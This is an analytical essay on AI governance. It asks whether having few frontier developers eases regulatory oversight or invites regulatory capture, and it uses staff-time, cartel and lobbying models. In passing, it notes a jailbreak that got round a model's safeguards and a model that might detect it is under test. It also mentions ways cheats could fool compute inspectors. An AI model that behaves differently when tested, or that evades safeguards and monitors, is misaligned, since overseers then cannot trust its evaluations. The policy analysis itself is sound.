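# Are fewer frontier AI developers easier to oversee or better able to capture their regulators?

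## What overseeing a developer requires, and what capturing an overseer means

Frontier developers are the companies and projects that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. There are only a few, and most proposals for governing advanced AI depend on oversight by a public agency, a hired auditor, or an inspector acting for several governments. People who work on these proposals disagree about how the small number of developers affects oversight. Some expect a regulator to know five companies far better than it could know fifty. Others expect five companies with that much money and expertise to end up steering the regulator. Still others think the number matters less than how the overseeing institutions work.

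An exchange on 30 November 2026 is typical of the dispute. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for binding legislation on frontier developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would range from compulsory risk assessments to limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford but startups cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He replied the same day, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Oversight and capture are both loose words in this exchange, and each covers several things that can occur separately.

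### Who the frontier developers are

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known of the group, but Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies also train very capable models. The group is small because training is expensive. A developer pays for a training run before the model earns anything, and the bill rises with the amount of computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Training runs are only part of the expense. Anthropic's listing documents show more than $100 billion of liabilities for computing and data centres, according to *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, an OhmyNews column critical of Amodei.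 The number of frontier developers depends on how a law defines them. A framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also pass a size test, such as $500 million in AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times that threshold, so without the size test the framework could cover developers well below the frontier.

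### Detecting, judging and compelling

Overseeing a developer means finding out what it does, judging that against a standard, and making the developer change course when it falls short. Without the power to compel changes, an overseer can do little more than publish its findings. If it has that power but no good way of detecting problems, it will act late or on rumour.

Detecting problems is hard because the developer knows more about its systems and their risks than the overseer does. Testing the products on sale closes only part of that gap. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting by their colleague Madison Mills that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. An outsider who tests only released models would never examine those systems. This is why there is interest in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work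 inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Overseers can also learn from incident reports, documents that a developer must hand over on request, staff who come forward, and inspections of data centres.

Judging requires a standard and people competent to apply it. Amodei has pointed to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires aircraft to pass technical inspection before they fly. But an aircraft inspector can compare a part with a specification that engineers broadly accept. No agreed specification sets the acceptable likelihood of a model escaping its operator's control. Test scores don't settle how much risk is too much, so two honest overseers could reach opposite verdicts from the same results.

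An overseer can compel a developer with measures ranging from bad publicity to fines to an order that takes a model off the market or stops a training run. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes giving government the power to stop or discourage the release of a model that carries a serious risk of catastrophe.

An episode from that month shows how unevenly the steps can develop. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told US officials about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, which worked on Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and a second model, Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to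 do this, and that the restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The compulsion was fast and strong, but detection depended on another company choosing to report the jailbreak. In judging the case, officials cited national security, but no statute specified how robust Anthropic's safeguards had to be, and outsiders had no published rule against which to check the decision. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this kind of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statute or ordinary rulemaking.

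Regulators, auditors and verifiers differ in how much they contribute to each of these steps. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set rules for developers and enforce them. It may detect and judge for itself, but its distinctive role is to compel developers that refuse to cooperate. An auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's models, processes or claims, usually under contract or licence. Auditors can detect and judge, and they bring technical staff whom a government may struggle to hire. If the developer ignores an auditor's findings, the auditor can refuse to sign or can resign, but any further action has to come from somebody else.

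A verifier checks whether the parties to an agreement keep it, for example by inspecting data centres to see whether a company or country is training a model it promised not to train. The agreement sets the standard, so a verifier needs less discretion than a regulator and can often rely on cruder facts, such as how many chips a building holds and how much power they draw. Its findings matter most when the parties are rivals who don't trust each other's word. The parties comply mainly because the others might otherwise abandon the deal.

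Some bodies mix these roles. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American broker-dealers. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, and that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees and approves its work. An industry body for AI could probably detect and judge without such backing, but it is much less clear what it would do about a member that chose to leave.

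### Regulatory capture and indispensability

In *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguishes a broad sense of capture from a narrow one. In the broad sense, special interests affect any kind of state intervention, including taxes and foreign policy. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. A useful definition for frontier AI lies between the two. Capture is the process by which an industry gets public rules or their enforcement to serve its interests instead of the public's.

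The words "instead of" matter there because a company may lobby for a rule and profit from it without having captured anyone, provided that an agency which cared only about the public would have written much the same rule. Nobody can observe that hypothetical agency, so an accusation of capture is easy to make and hard to refute, and a firm's enthusiasm for a rule is weak evidence of capture by itself.

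Capture can work through the wording of rules. In autumn 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers was leaked. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, it would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, allowed developers to pay their own evaluators, and let the government block a dangerous model only under conditions so strict that critics doubted any government would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei's essay of 30 November instead asks for a federal law that mainly sets a floor and lets states go further. Drafting a bill is ordinary lobbying, and Congress has not enacted this one. The drafting would become capture if lawmakers without the staff to write their own text passed terms that served the company at the public's expense.

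Capture can also work through lenient enforcement, without any change to the wording of the rules. The agency inspects rarely, accepts the firm's explanation, or settles for a small fine. Outsiders struggle to recognise this, because leniency and good judgement can produce the same record. The June restriction on Anthropic ended after a few weeks of private talks, as one would expect whether the company had fixed the problem or officials had given way.

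Finally, regulators may come to think like the firms they regulate. They read the same papers, hire from the same companies and learn to see a proposed rule first as a burden on engineers. This can happen without a bribe or the promise of a job, and the officials may be sincere. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised a version of this concern about Sacks, asking whether he was being hypocritical in accusing Anthropic of capture when he and others on the White House AI team came from moneyed technology interests in Silicon Valley. A shared background could spread such thinking, but showing that it did would require finding decisions that officials with other backgrounds would have made differently.

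In the AI debate, "capture" often refers more narrowly to rules that keep rivals out. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic's proposals to approval rules for generic drugs that are written by the makers of the original drugs and are so costly to meet that no generic reaches the market. But a captured rule can just as well be too weak, sparing every developer, large or small, a precaution that the public needs. Fixing the first problem means loosening the rules, while fixing the second means tightening them.

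Indispensability is a separate problem from capture. A firm is indispensable when its suspension or failure would harm the government or the economy more than the government will tolerate. Large banks are a familiar example. The regulator of such a firm may be loyal to the public and know exactly what the firm did wrong, yet still not punish it, because the punishment would hurt hospitals, armies or pension funds that depend on the firm. Replacing a captured official with an honest one therefore doesn't solve the problem. Capture can weaken any step of oversight, whereas indispensability mainly weakens compulsion.

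### Two causal claims

Arguments about capture in AI regularly conflate two causal claims. The entry-barrier claim is that regulation reduces the number of firms, and the small-numbers claim is that having few firms corrupts regulation.

Sacks's complaint about fixed costs is an example of the entry-barrier claim. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and 2 per cent for one that earns $500 million. The effect is probably modest at the frontier itself, since any company that can pay to develop a leading model can also pay for the paperwork. It is greater for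 firms some way below the frontier, but only if the law's threshold covers them. Sacks has conceded something close to this. In October he wrote that some of the ideas in the Anthropic draft "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces.

The small-numbers claim could hold even if regulation did nothing to reduce the number of developers. Training costs alone could limit the field to a handful of companies, which could then find it easy to agree on what they want from government and to fund the effort to get it. If so, a law that exempted every startup would still leave the agency vulnerable to capture by those companies.

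The entry-barrier claim and the small-numbers claim can each be true while the other is false. For example, a strict and honest agency may drive out small firms without being captured. The claims also require different evidence. One would test the entry-barrier claim by comparing how many firms enter and leave a market before and after a rule, or on either side of its threshold. One would test the small-numbers claim by comparing rules and their enforcement across industries that are more and less concentrated. The two effects can also reinforce each other, if a costly rule drives firms out and the survivors then write the next rule, but anyone who claims this happens needs evidence for both steps.

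### Who holds formal power in December 2026

Capture presupposes an overseer with some power worth capturing. Formal power over frontier developers is spread thinly and unevenly.

| Body | Formal power over frontier developers | Date and status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Under the EU's AI Act, can demand documents, evaluate models, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market, and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026 |
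| California | SB 53 makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents; the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; the state will soon begin to designate and oversee independent verification bodies |
| New York | The RAISE Act imposes similar duties to publish and report | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | A state law will make frontier developers hire independent auditors | Duty still to come on 2 December 2026 |
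| US executive | No statute written for frontier AI; can turn export controls and informal pressure on developers | Export controls used in June 2026; voluntary accord with developers on 29 September; no new federal law by 2 December |
| UK AI Security Institute | No statutory power; tests models that developers agree to share | Position in September 2026 |

Ramzanali and Lenhart describe the state duties and the use of export controls. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the starting date for New York. Little had changed in Washington since October. VandeHei and Allen report "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, dated 12 September.

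The American states rely mostly on what developers report about themselves, though auditors and verification bodies are planned. Only the EU and the US executive can take a model away from its users. The EU's power is statutory but covers only its own market, so it cannot halt a training run in California. The US executive relies on a law written for exports, which a president can decline to use. Congress could replace that arrangement in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, though Parekh notes that any bill would still need the president's signature.

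## The case that fewer developers are easier to oversee

Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 paper on British AI policy). Many people who work on frontier regulation also treat the small number of companies as an advantage the regulator already has, though few want to shrink the number further. They argue that an agency with limited staff can get to know a handful of developers well, aim its rules at them, inspect the machines they depend on, and perhaps help them agree on a common limit.

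### Staff time

Overseeing a frontier developer takes people who can read a training log and notice a badly designed test. AI companies pay such people very well, so governments struggle to hire them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect technical competence in government to stay scarce even with unlimited funding. They think anyone who wants frontier regulation to succeed should treat not spreading that competence too thin as a chief priority.

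A simple formula shows why spreading it thin does so much damage. Suppose an agency has H staff-years of expert time and divides them equally among n developers. Before the staff can find out anything useful about a developer, they have to learn how it trains its models, where it keeps them and who can approve a release. Call the cost of that learning F staff-years per developer. The time left for scrutinising each one is then

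H/n − F

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has 120 staff-years (H) and needs 8 (F) to learn about each developer. With four developers, each gets 30 staff-years, of which 22 remain after the learning. With twelve, each gets 10, of which 2 remain. Tripling the number of developers cuts the scrutiny of each by a factor of eleven, because the agency spends those 8 staff-years twelve times instead of four. With fifteen developers (H divided by F), learning would take up all the staff's time.

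The result depends on H staying fixed. An agency with 360 staff-years could give twelve developers 22 each, so a large field is not a problem if the government can hire in proportion. F could also be lower if the twelve developers work in similar ways, because what staff learn at one will help them at the next. An F of 4 would leave 6 staff-years per developer instead of 2. But bigger companies may be harder to learn, which would raise F. If each of the four were a conglomerate with an F of 20, each would get only 10 staff-years. The argument is therefore strongest where experts are very scarce and the few developers are no more complicated than the many would have been. Whether overseers actually learn more about each firm in a smaller field is an empirical question.

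Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suspects that regulators have implicitly relied on having only a few leading companies to track. He notes that the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model so broadly that the AI Office could not evaluate everything the definition might cover, and he thinks a more scattered frontier could overwhelm the UK AI Security Institute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that extending rules to companies that modify somebody else's model would take more resources for monitoring and enforcement. Some of these companies might not comply if they thought the risk of enforcement was low, which would leave the same overstretched staff with more violations to find.

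### Knowing whom to watch

A field is legible to a regulator when the regulator can tell who is in it, what they are doing and roughly what they will do next. Ball argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the small number of firms makes frontier development "relatively legible to the law without a massive near-term boost in state capacity". In a later paper for the Carnegie Endowment, he and Ramakrishnan built on this argument to propose entity-based regulation, in which rules are triggered by what a company is and does as a whole rather than by a single model or use.

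The paper mainly criticizes the compute threshold. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, which performed better with more computing time per question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Even counting the FLOP is difficult, because it is unclear whether the total should include the computing that produced synthetic training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted halfway. Regulators could answer such questions, but doing so would take up experts' time without making anyone safer.

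Companies change more slowly than models do. As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. An overseer of whole companies could examine risks that are not tied to a particular model, such as a poorly guarded algorithmic secret, an unvetted employee, or an internal safety committee that management has quietly abolished. Developers would report at regular intervals and before major decisions, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model.

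One objection is that a developer might divide its research spending among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Banking and labour law already have ways of treating linked companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect these to work even better here, because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier that an attempt at evasion would be "particularly obvious". That seems right for companies that sell their models, but it is less convincing for a trading firm or a state laboratory that builds a powerful model and keeps it to itself.

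American proposals now combine the two kinds of trigger. Anthropic's June framework pairs its compute threshold with a size test. A developer could meet that test through AI revenue or, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by spending more than $1 billion a year on research. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, has several tiers. The strictest covers companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from bank regulation and proposes a tier of "systemically important" AI institutions whose obligations grow with their overall footprint.

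These proposals limit how many developers the law covers, not how many exist. If twelve developers can build dangerous systems and the law covers four, the agency can devote 22 staff-years to each of the four by ignoring the other eight. That is reasonable if the eight are far less dangerous, but not if they are only slightly behind.

Caputo argues that governance had two advantages, "legibility and efficiency", because developers made most of their progress by enlarging pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Progress was legible because researchers had found scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data and computing put into it. A regulator who followed the big purchases of chips and energy could therefore see who was about to advance, and roughly how far. Governance was efficient because the rules could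 apply only to a few large companies that could afford to comply, and leave users alone.

Caputo warned early in 2025 that this might end. If pretraining stopped paying off, he reasoned, the leaders' progress would stall, chips would become easier to get, and many newcomers would enter the field. But he also described how the leaders might stay ahead by scaling something else, such as the computing power a model uses to reason, synthetic data production, or automated research.

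Developers still pretrain new models. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Frontier development is still very expensive, so a regulator can still identify the leading developers. Their models' capabilities have probably become harder to predict, because measuring pretraining compute now misses much of what makes a model capable.

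Caputo doesn't recommend keeping the number of developers small on purpose. He warns that trying to keep or recreate bottlenecks could artificially concentrate the industry and give companies openings for rent seeking and regulatory capture.

A small set of covered firms also makes it practical to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An AI developer might claim that a model, with its safeguards on, cannot give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon. The developer would break this into smaller claims, for example that the model lacks certain knowledge and that the safeguards catch attempts to extract the rest, and give evidence for each. A reviewer then looks for flaws in the argument, such as that the model may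 have detected that it was being tested, or that a customer could switch the safeguard off.

This approach suits a technology with no agreed specification, because the developer has to say what would make its system safe and the regulator only has to find the weak points. But reviews are slow, because two developers may argue for safety in completely different ways and the reviewer can't work through a standard list. Suppose a proper review takes three staff-years. With 22 staff-years per developer, the agency in the earlier example could review several cases and rerun some of the tests behind them. If it had only two staff-years per developer, it could not finish a single review and would probably fall back on a checklist or approve any case that read well.

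The FRONTIER Act reserves a similar judgement for its top tier. A licensed outside organisation would decide whether a very large developer's published safety framework, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. Amuse on X objects that this works only if more than a handful of organisations can review frameworks in reasonable time. Limiting the tier to very large developers reduces the demand for reviewers, but somebody still has to train enough of them.

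### Counting chips and megawatts

Outsiders can observe the machines that train a frontier model more easily than they can observe what a company's software does. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the best-known statement of this idea, Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that governments can detect computing power, measure it and deny people access to it, and that its supply chain is very concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Algorithms and datasets, by contrast, are easy to copy.

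Physical inspection works best against the largest training runs and gets much harder as the size of a dangerous run falls. Leading models take around 10²⁷ FLOP to train. If each chip manages 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and training lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip contributes 7.8 × 10²¹ operations and the run needs roughly 130,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site needs nearly 200 megawatts. A model at the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would need a hundredth of that, about 1,300 chips drawing 2 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building could hold.

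An inspector could start with suppliers' records to see who bought how many chips and whether the chips are still where the buyer said they would be. At the data centre, the inspector could count chips, read power meters and check the speed of the connections between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how power draw might show whether a site is developing a model or serving users with a finished one. For undeclared sites, it suggests satellite and infrared images, documents from makers of specialised data-centre equipment, and inspections of suspicious buildings. It also recommends whistleblower programmes and tracking chips from owner to owner, because these could work even if a developer split its project among many small sites.

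Draft international agreements rely heavily on these methods. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), governments would accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at declared data centres. If the agreement's technical body could not be confident that a site was complying, the operator would have to switch off the chips, and inspectors or approved devices would confirm that they stayed off. Another option in the draft is to limit the connections between chips. Thousands of chips must constantly exchange results in a large training run, but answering users' questions takes much less traffic, so a site with slow connections could serve users but would be poorly suited to training a large model. The draft compares these measures to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly supplements its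 visits with round-the-clock surveillance.

Verification has serious weaknesses, which its supporters acknowledge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a cheat could divide a large run among several innocent-looking data centres, and that a government in control of the data centres could make training hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Operators might be able to fake high-level signals such as power draw with only a small loss of performance. Limits on connections seem harder to fake but have many drawbacks. Better algorithms also keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability, so inspectors would have to lower their threshold and visit more buildings every year.

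Inspectors count sites and chips, though, not companies. Twelve developers that rent from three cloud providers might be easier to inspect than one developer with forty sites of its own. Physical verification is feasible because training is expensive and the hardware comes from few suppliers. The expense also limits the number of developers, so verification is usually feasible where developers are few, but a merger between two developers wouldn't by itself reduce the number of chips to count. Mehta's proposal reflects this by regulating the main compute providers as well as the frontier projects.

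### Agreeing on a limit

Oversight is easier when developers don't feel they have to rush, and a developer is more likely to hold back if it knows its rivals will too. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) sets out a plan for this. Each frontier company would first admit embedded evaluators to confirm that it was keeping its promises. The companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. OpenAI matched the commitment on evaluators within a day, according to *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall column hostile to the plan.

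Economists have a standard model of cartels that shows why numbers matter. Suppose n firms share a market equally as long as they all keep an agreement. A firm that cheats takes the whole market for one period, after which the agreement collapses and nobody makes any profit. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a firm values a pound of next period's profit compared with a pound today. Keeping the agreement is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) times one period's total profit, while cheating is worth exactly one period's total profit. The agreement holds if

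δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Firms can sustain an agreed price only if they care enough about future profits. If δ is the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, it has to be at least 0.75 with four firms and at least 0.92 with twelve. A firm in a larger group has a smaller share of the profits to lose, so it must be more patient to resist undercutting the others. The same reasoning applies if the firms agree on a limit to AI development instead of a price.

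The model depends on two assumptions that might fail for AI. One is that the other parties notice cheating, which is why Amodei puts evaluators first. The other is that they can do something about it afterwards. In the same essay, he reports that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has driven much faster progress since the summer. If a few months of secret work could give one developer a permanent lead, the threat of later retaliation would not deter it, and having four parties rather than twelve would add little safety.

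David Sacks drew a different conclusion from the small number of frontier developers. "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that the two companies had a duopoly, so if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without permission, a regulatory approval process or an antitrust exemption. He has a point that the fewer companies there are, the less they need a government to bring them together. But he also called the proposed coordination a cartel, and he is right that the features that make a safety agreement easy to reach would also make it easy to agree on prices.

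In autumn 2026, one developer's caution did not visibly slow another, even among a handful of companies. Anthropic delayed its next training run and paused the general release of new frontier models. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. Google had not signed anything that required it to wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei is calling for binding legislation. He now considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

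How easily the companies can agree matters less, however, if the rules are compulsory. Congress can impose a limit on twelve developers without the consent of any of them. Having few parties helps most where nobody can legislate for all of them, mainly in agreements between countries.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a partnership of American and allied governments with private companies that would carry out most frontier training, reducing the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". The paper defends this partly on the grounds that rising costs would leave very few developers training frontier models anyway. A single project would also have no rival inside the alliance to race against. The paper accepts that the project would concentrate power, and says that Congress and the courts would have to scrutinise it closely.

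### Foreign developers and open-weight models

All four arguments assume that the overseer can reach most of the developers that matter. A country with four frontier companies may still face many capable developers abroad. Some publish open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter, so no company controls how people use them.

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. Estimates of the gap vary:

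| Comparison | Estimated gap | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Open models against the best closed ones | About four months | Townhall column, September 2026 |
| Chinese models against US frontier models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Amodei, November 2026, as Freedom Bunker reports |
| Chinese developers that train on the outputs of US models | "Within a few months" | Amodei, July 2026, as Hindustan Times reports |
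| Top Chinese model against top US model | 2.7% in performance | Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as Hindustan Times reports |

None of these figures is precise. The Townhall columnist opposes rules that would burden open models, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, so each has reasons to prefer some numbers over others. The Stanford figure, from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, is a difference in scores and can't be converted into months. Still, every time estimate in the table is a year or less. On these figures, close oversight of the leading developers mostly gives the public time to prepare. If evaluators find that a new closed model can do something dangerous, there may be four months to a year before a less supervised developer can offer the same thing.

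Strict rules could use up some of that time. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build its successors, with an exception for safety work. If the whole wait became delay, it would use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead. The real delay would be shorter, since other work could continue, but the comparison shows why people who worry about China resist even modest waiting periods. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement.

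The gap might also shrink for reasons that no regulator controls. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models what happens if each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement than the last. Developers with modest budgets then approach the capabilities of the leaders, and restricting total compute no longer keeps those capabilities scarce. It concludes that governments would have to monitor far more systems or find something else to regulate. This is a projection, and its authors stress that the field changes quickly, but if it is right, the number of developers that deserve attention will grow regardless of government policy.

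Defenders of a narrow regime can partly answer this objection by pointing out that some followers are close behind because they copy the leaders. Amodei argues that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Other followers could benefit from stolen secrets. An overseer that makes the few leaders protect their models and research better would therefore also slow down developers outside its jurisdiction. How much it would slow them depends on how much of their progress comes from copying, which is disputed.

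The more general reply is that the line between covered and uncovered developers can be based on capability. Anthropic's June framework calls for reviewing its thresholds at least once a year and eventually replacing compute with measures of capability, since the computing needed for a dangerous model will probably fall, as The Decoder reports. Amodei's November essay proposes that a qualified agency set the capability thresholds but gives no values, Diario TI notes. Amodei also wants open and closed models to pass the same mandatory tests before release. The rules would then cover any developer that became dangerous, however small it was and however it distributed its models.

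This reply complicates the argument about staff time. If the threshold is a fixed level of danger, more developers will cross it every year as training gets cheaper. The agency that began with four developers and 22 staff-years for each could end up with twelve developers and two staff-years for each. If the threshold instead rises with the frontier, the list stays short, but the agency stops monitoring developers who can do what the leaders could do last year. To avoid this choice, the agency would have to grow or find a way to monitor the developers behind the frontier with fewer staff. Caputo suggests tracking the few main sources of technical progress instead of every company, and reviewing similar models as a group. That would save staff time, although he admits that it works only while regulators can predict where the risks will come from.

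Ball and Ramakrishnan point out another drawback of capability thresholds. If finding a dangerous capability is what brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Spending thresholds avoid this problem but miss dangerous projects that cost little.

Moving the line also doesn't extend a country's jurisdiction. American law can keep a Chinese model out of American products and restrict the sale of chips to its developer, but it cannot put an inspector in the developer's offices. Mehta thinks that agreement on basic standards among the United States, the EU and one more major jurisdiction would strongly discourage companies from moving to wherever the rules are weakest. Such an agreement would do less to deter a government that wants the capability for itself.

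Ball and Ramakrishnan concede most of this. They write that regulating the largest companies may not be adequate if highly dangerous capabilities spread widely, though it would still be necessary because the most advanced systems will pose risks of their own. They say they "do not have any very good answer" for everything behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They do recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure resistant to attack, probably with the help of frontier models.

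## The case that a few developers can capture their regulators

An agency that knows four companies well might still not use that knowledge to serve the public. Those companies would gain a great deal from weak rules and lenient inspectors, and economists have given several reasons to expect a small group of firms to be good at getting them. Some of these reasons depend less on the number of firms than participants in the AI debate suggest.

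### Why firms ask for regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation. As a rule, he wrote, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson (2026) quotes this line in *Law Proofing the Future* to support his prediction that the largest technology companies will help write the rules meant to restrain them.

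Stigler analysed regulation as a market in which politicians supply favours to industries in return for votes and money. A government can subsidise an industry, keep newcomers out of it, hamper the makers of substitute products, or stop firms undercutting one another's prices. Stigler expected established firms to prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who claim a share of it. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline, had not approved a single new trunk carrier since Congress created it in 1938.

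Training costs already keep most newcomers out of frontier AI, so a licensing scheme would give the leading developers little extra protection from them. It could give much more protection from companies that are a few months behind and publish open-weight models, because those models are a close substitute at a low price. Stigler's theory implies that the leading developers would want a law that is strict with these companies and lenient with themselves.

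Stigler also noticed that small firms do better in politics than in the market. When American officials rationed imported oil, they gave small refiners more than a proportional share. AI start-ups are numerous and popular with politicians, so they have some political influence too. Under Stigler's theory, some firms in the industry will benefit from regulation, but they need not be the largest.

### Why a small group finds it easier to lobby

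A lax rule helps every firm in the industry, including those that did nothing to get it, so each firm would like another to pay for the lobbying. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups overcome this problem more easily than large ones, because each member gets a bigger share of the benefit.

Suppose a lax rule is worth B in total to n equal firms, and the lobbying needed to get it costs c. A firm will pay the whole cost by itself if

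B/n > c

Suppose the rule is worth B = $1 billion to the firms in total and lobbying for it costs c = $150 million. With four firms, each gains $250 million from the rule, so one firm could pay for all the lobbying and still net $100 million. With ten firms, each gains $100 million, so a firm that lobbied alone would lose $50 million. Lobbying alone is profitable with six firms or fewer, but not with seven or more.

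Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that anyone lobbies, since each of the four would prefer that another pay. If they all decide without knowing what the others will do, and all follow the same strategy, game theory gives a chance of about 51 per cent that nobody lobbies. With two firms, the chance falls to 9 per cent. Real companies can see who has hired lobbyists, so they are unlikely to wait for each other indefinitely, but the calculation shows that free-riding can be a problem even in a small group.

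When firms differ in size, the largest firm's share of the benefit matters more than the number of firms. If one firm in a group of ten would receive 40 per cent of the benefit, it would gain $400 million and would lobby alone even at the full cost of $150 million. Ten equal firms could split that cost, each paying $15 million to gain $100 million, but they would have difficulty making everyone contribute. Olson thought that associations manage this by giving members something that outsiders don't get, such as technical advice. An industry with a good trade association may therefore lobby as effectively as one with fewer firms and no such association.

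The public finds it much harder to organise. Suppose the lax rule costs Americans $3 billion. Spread over about 130 million households, that is about $23 each, too little for any of them to hire a lobbyist. But the public would be just as scattered if there were forty developers instead of four. This half of Olson's argument implies weak regulation of almost any organised industry, so it can't be a reason to prefer many developers to few.

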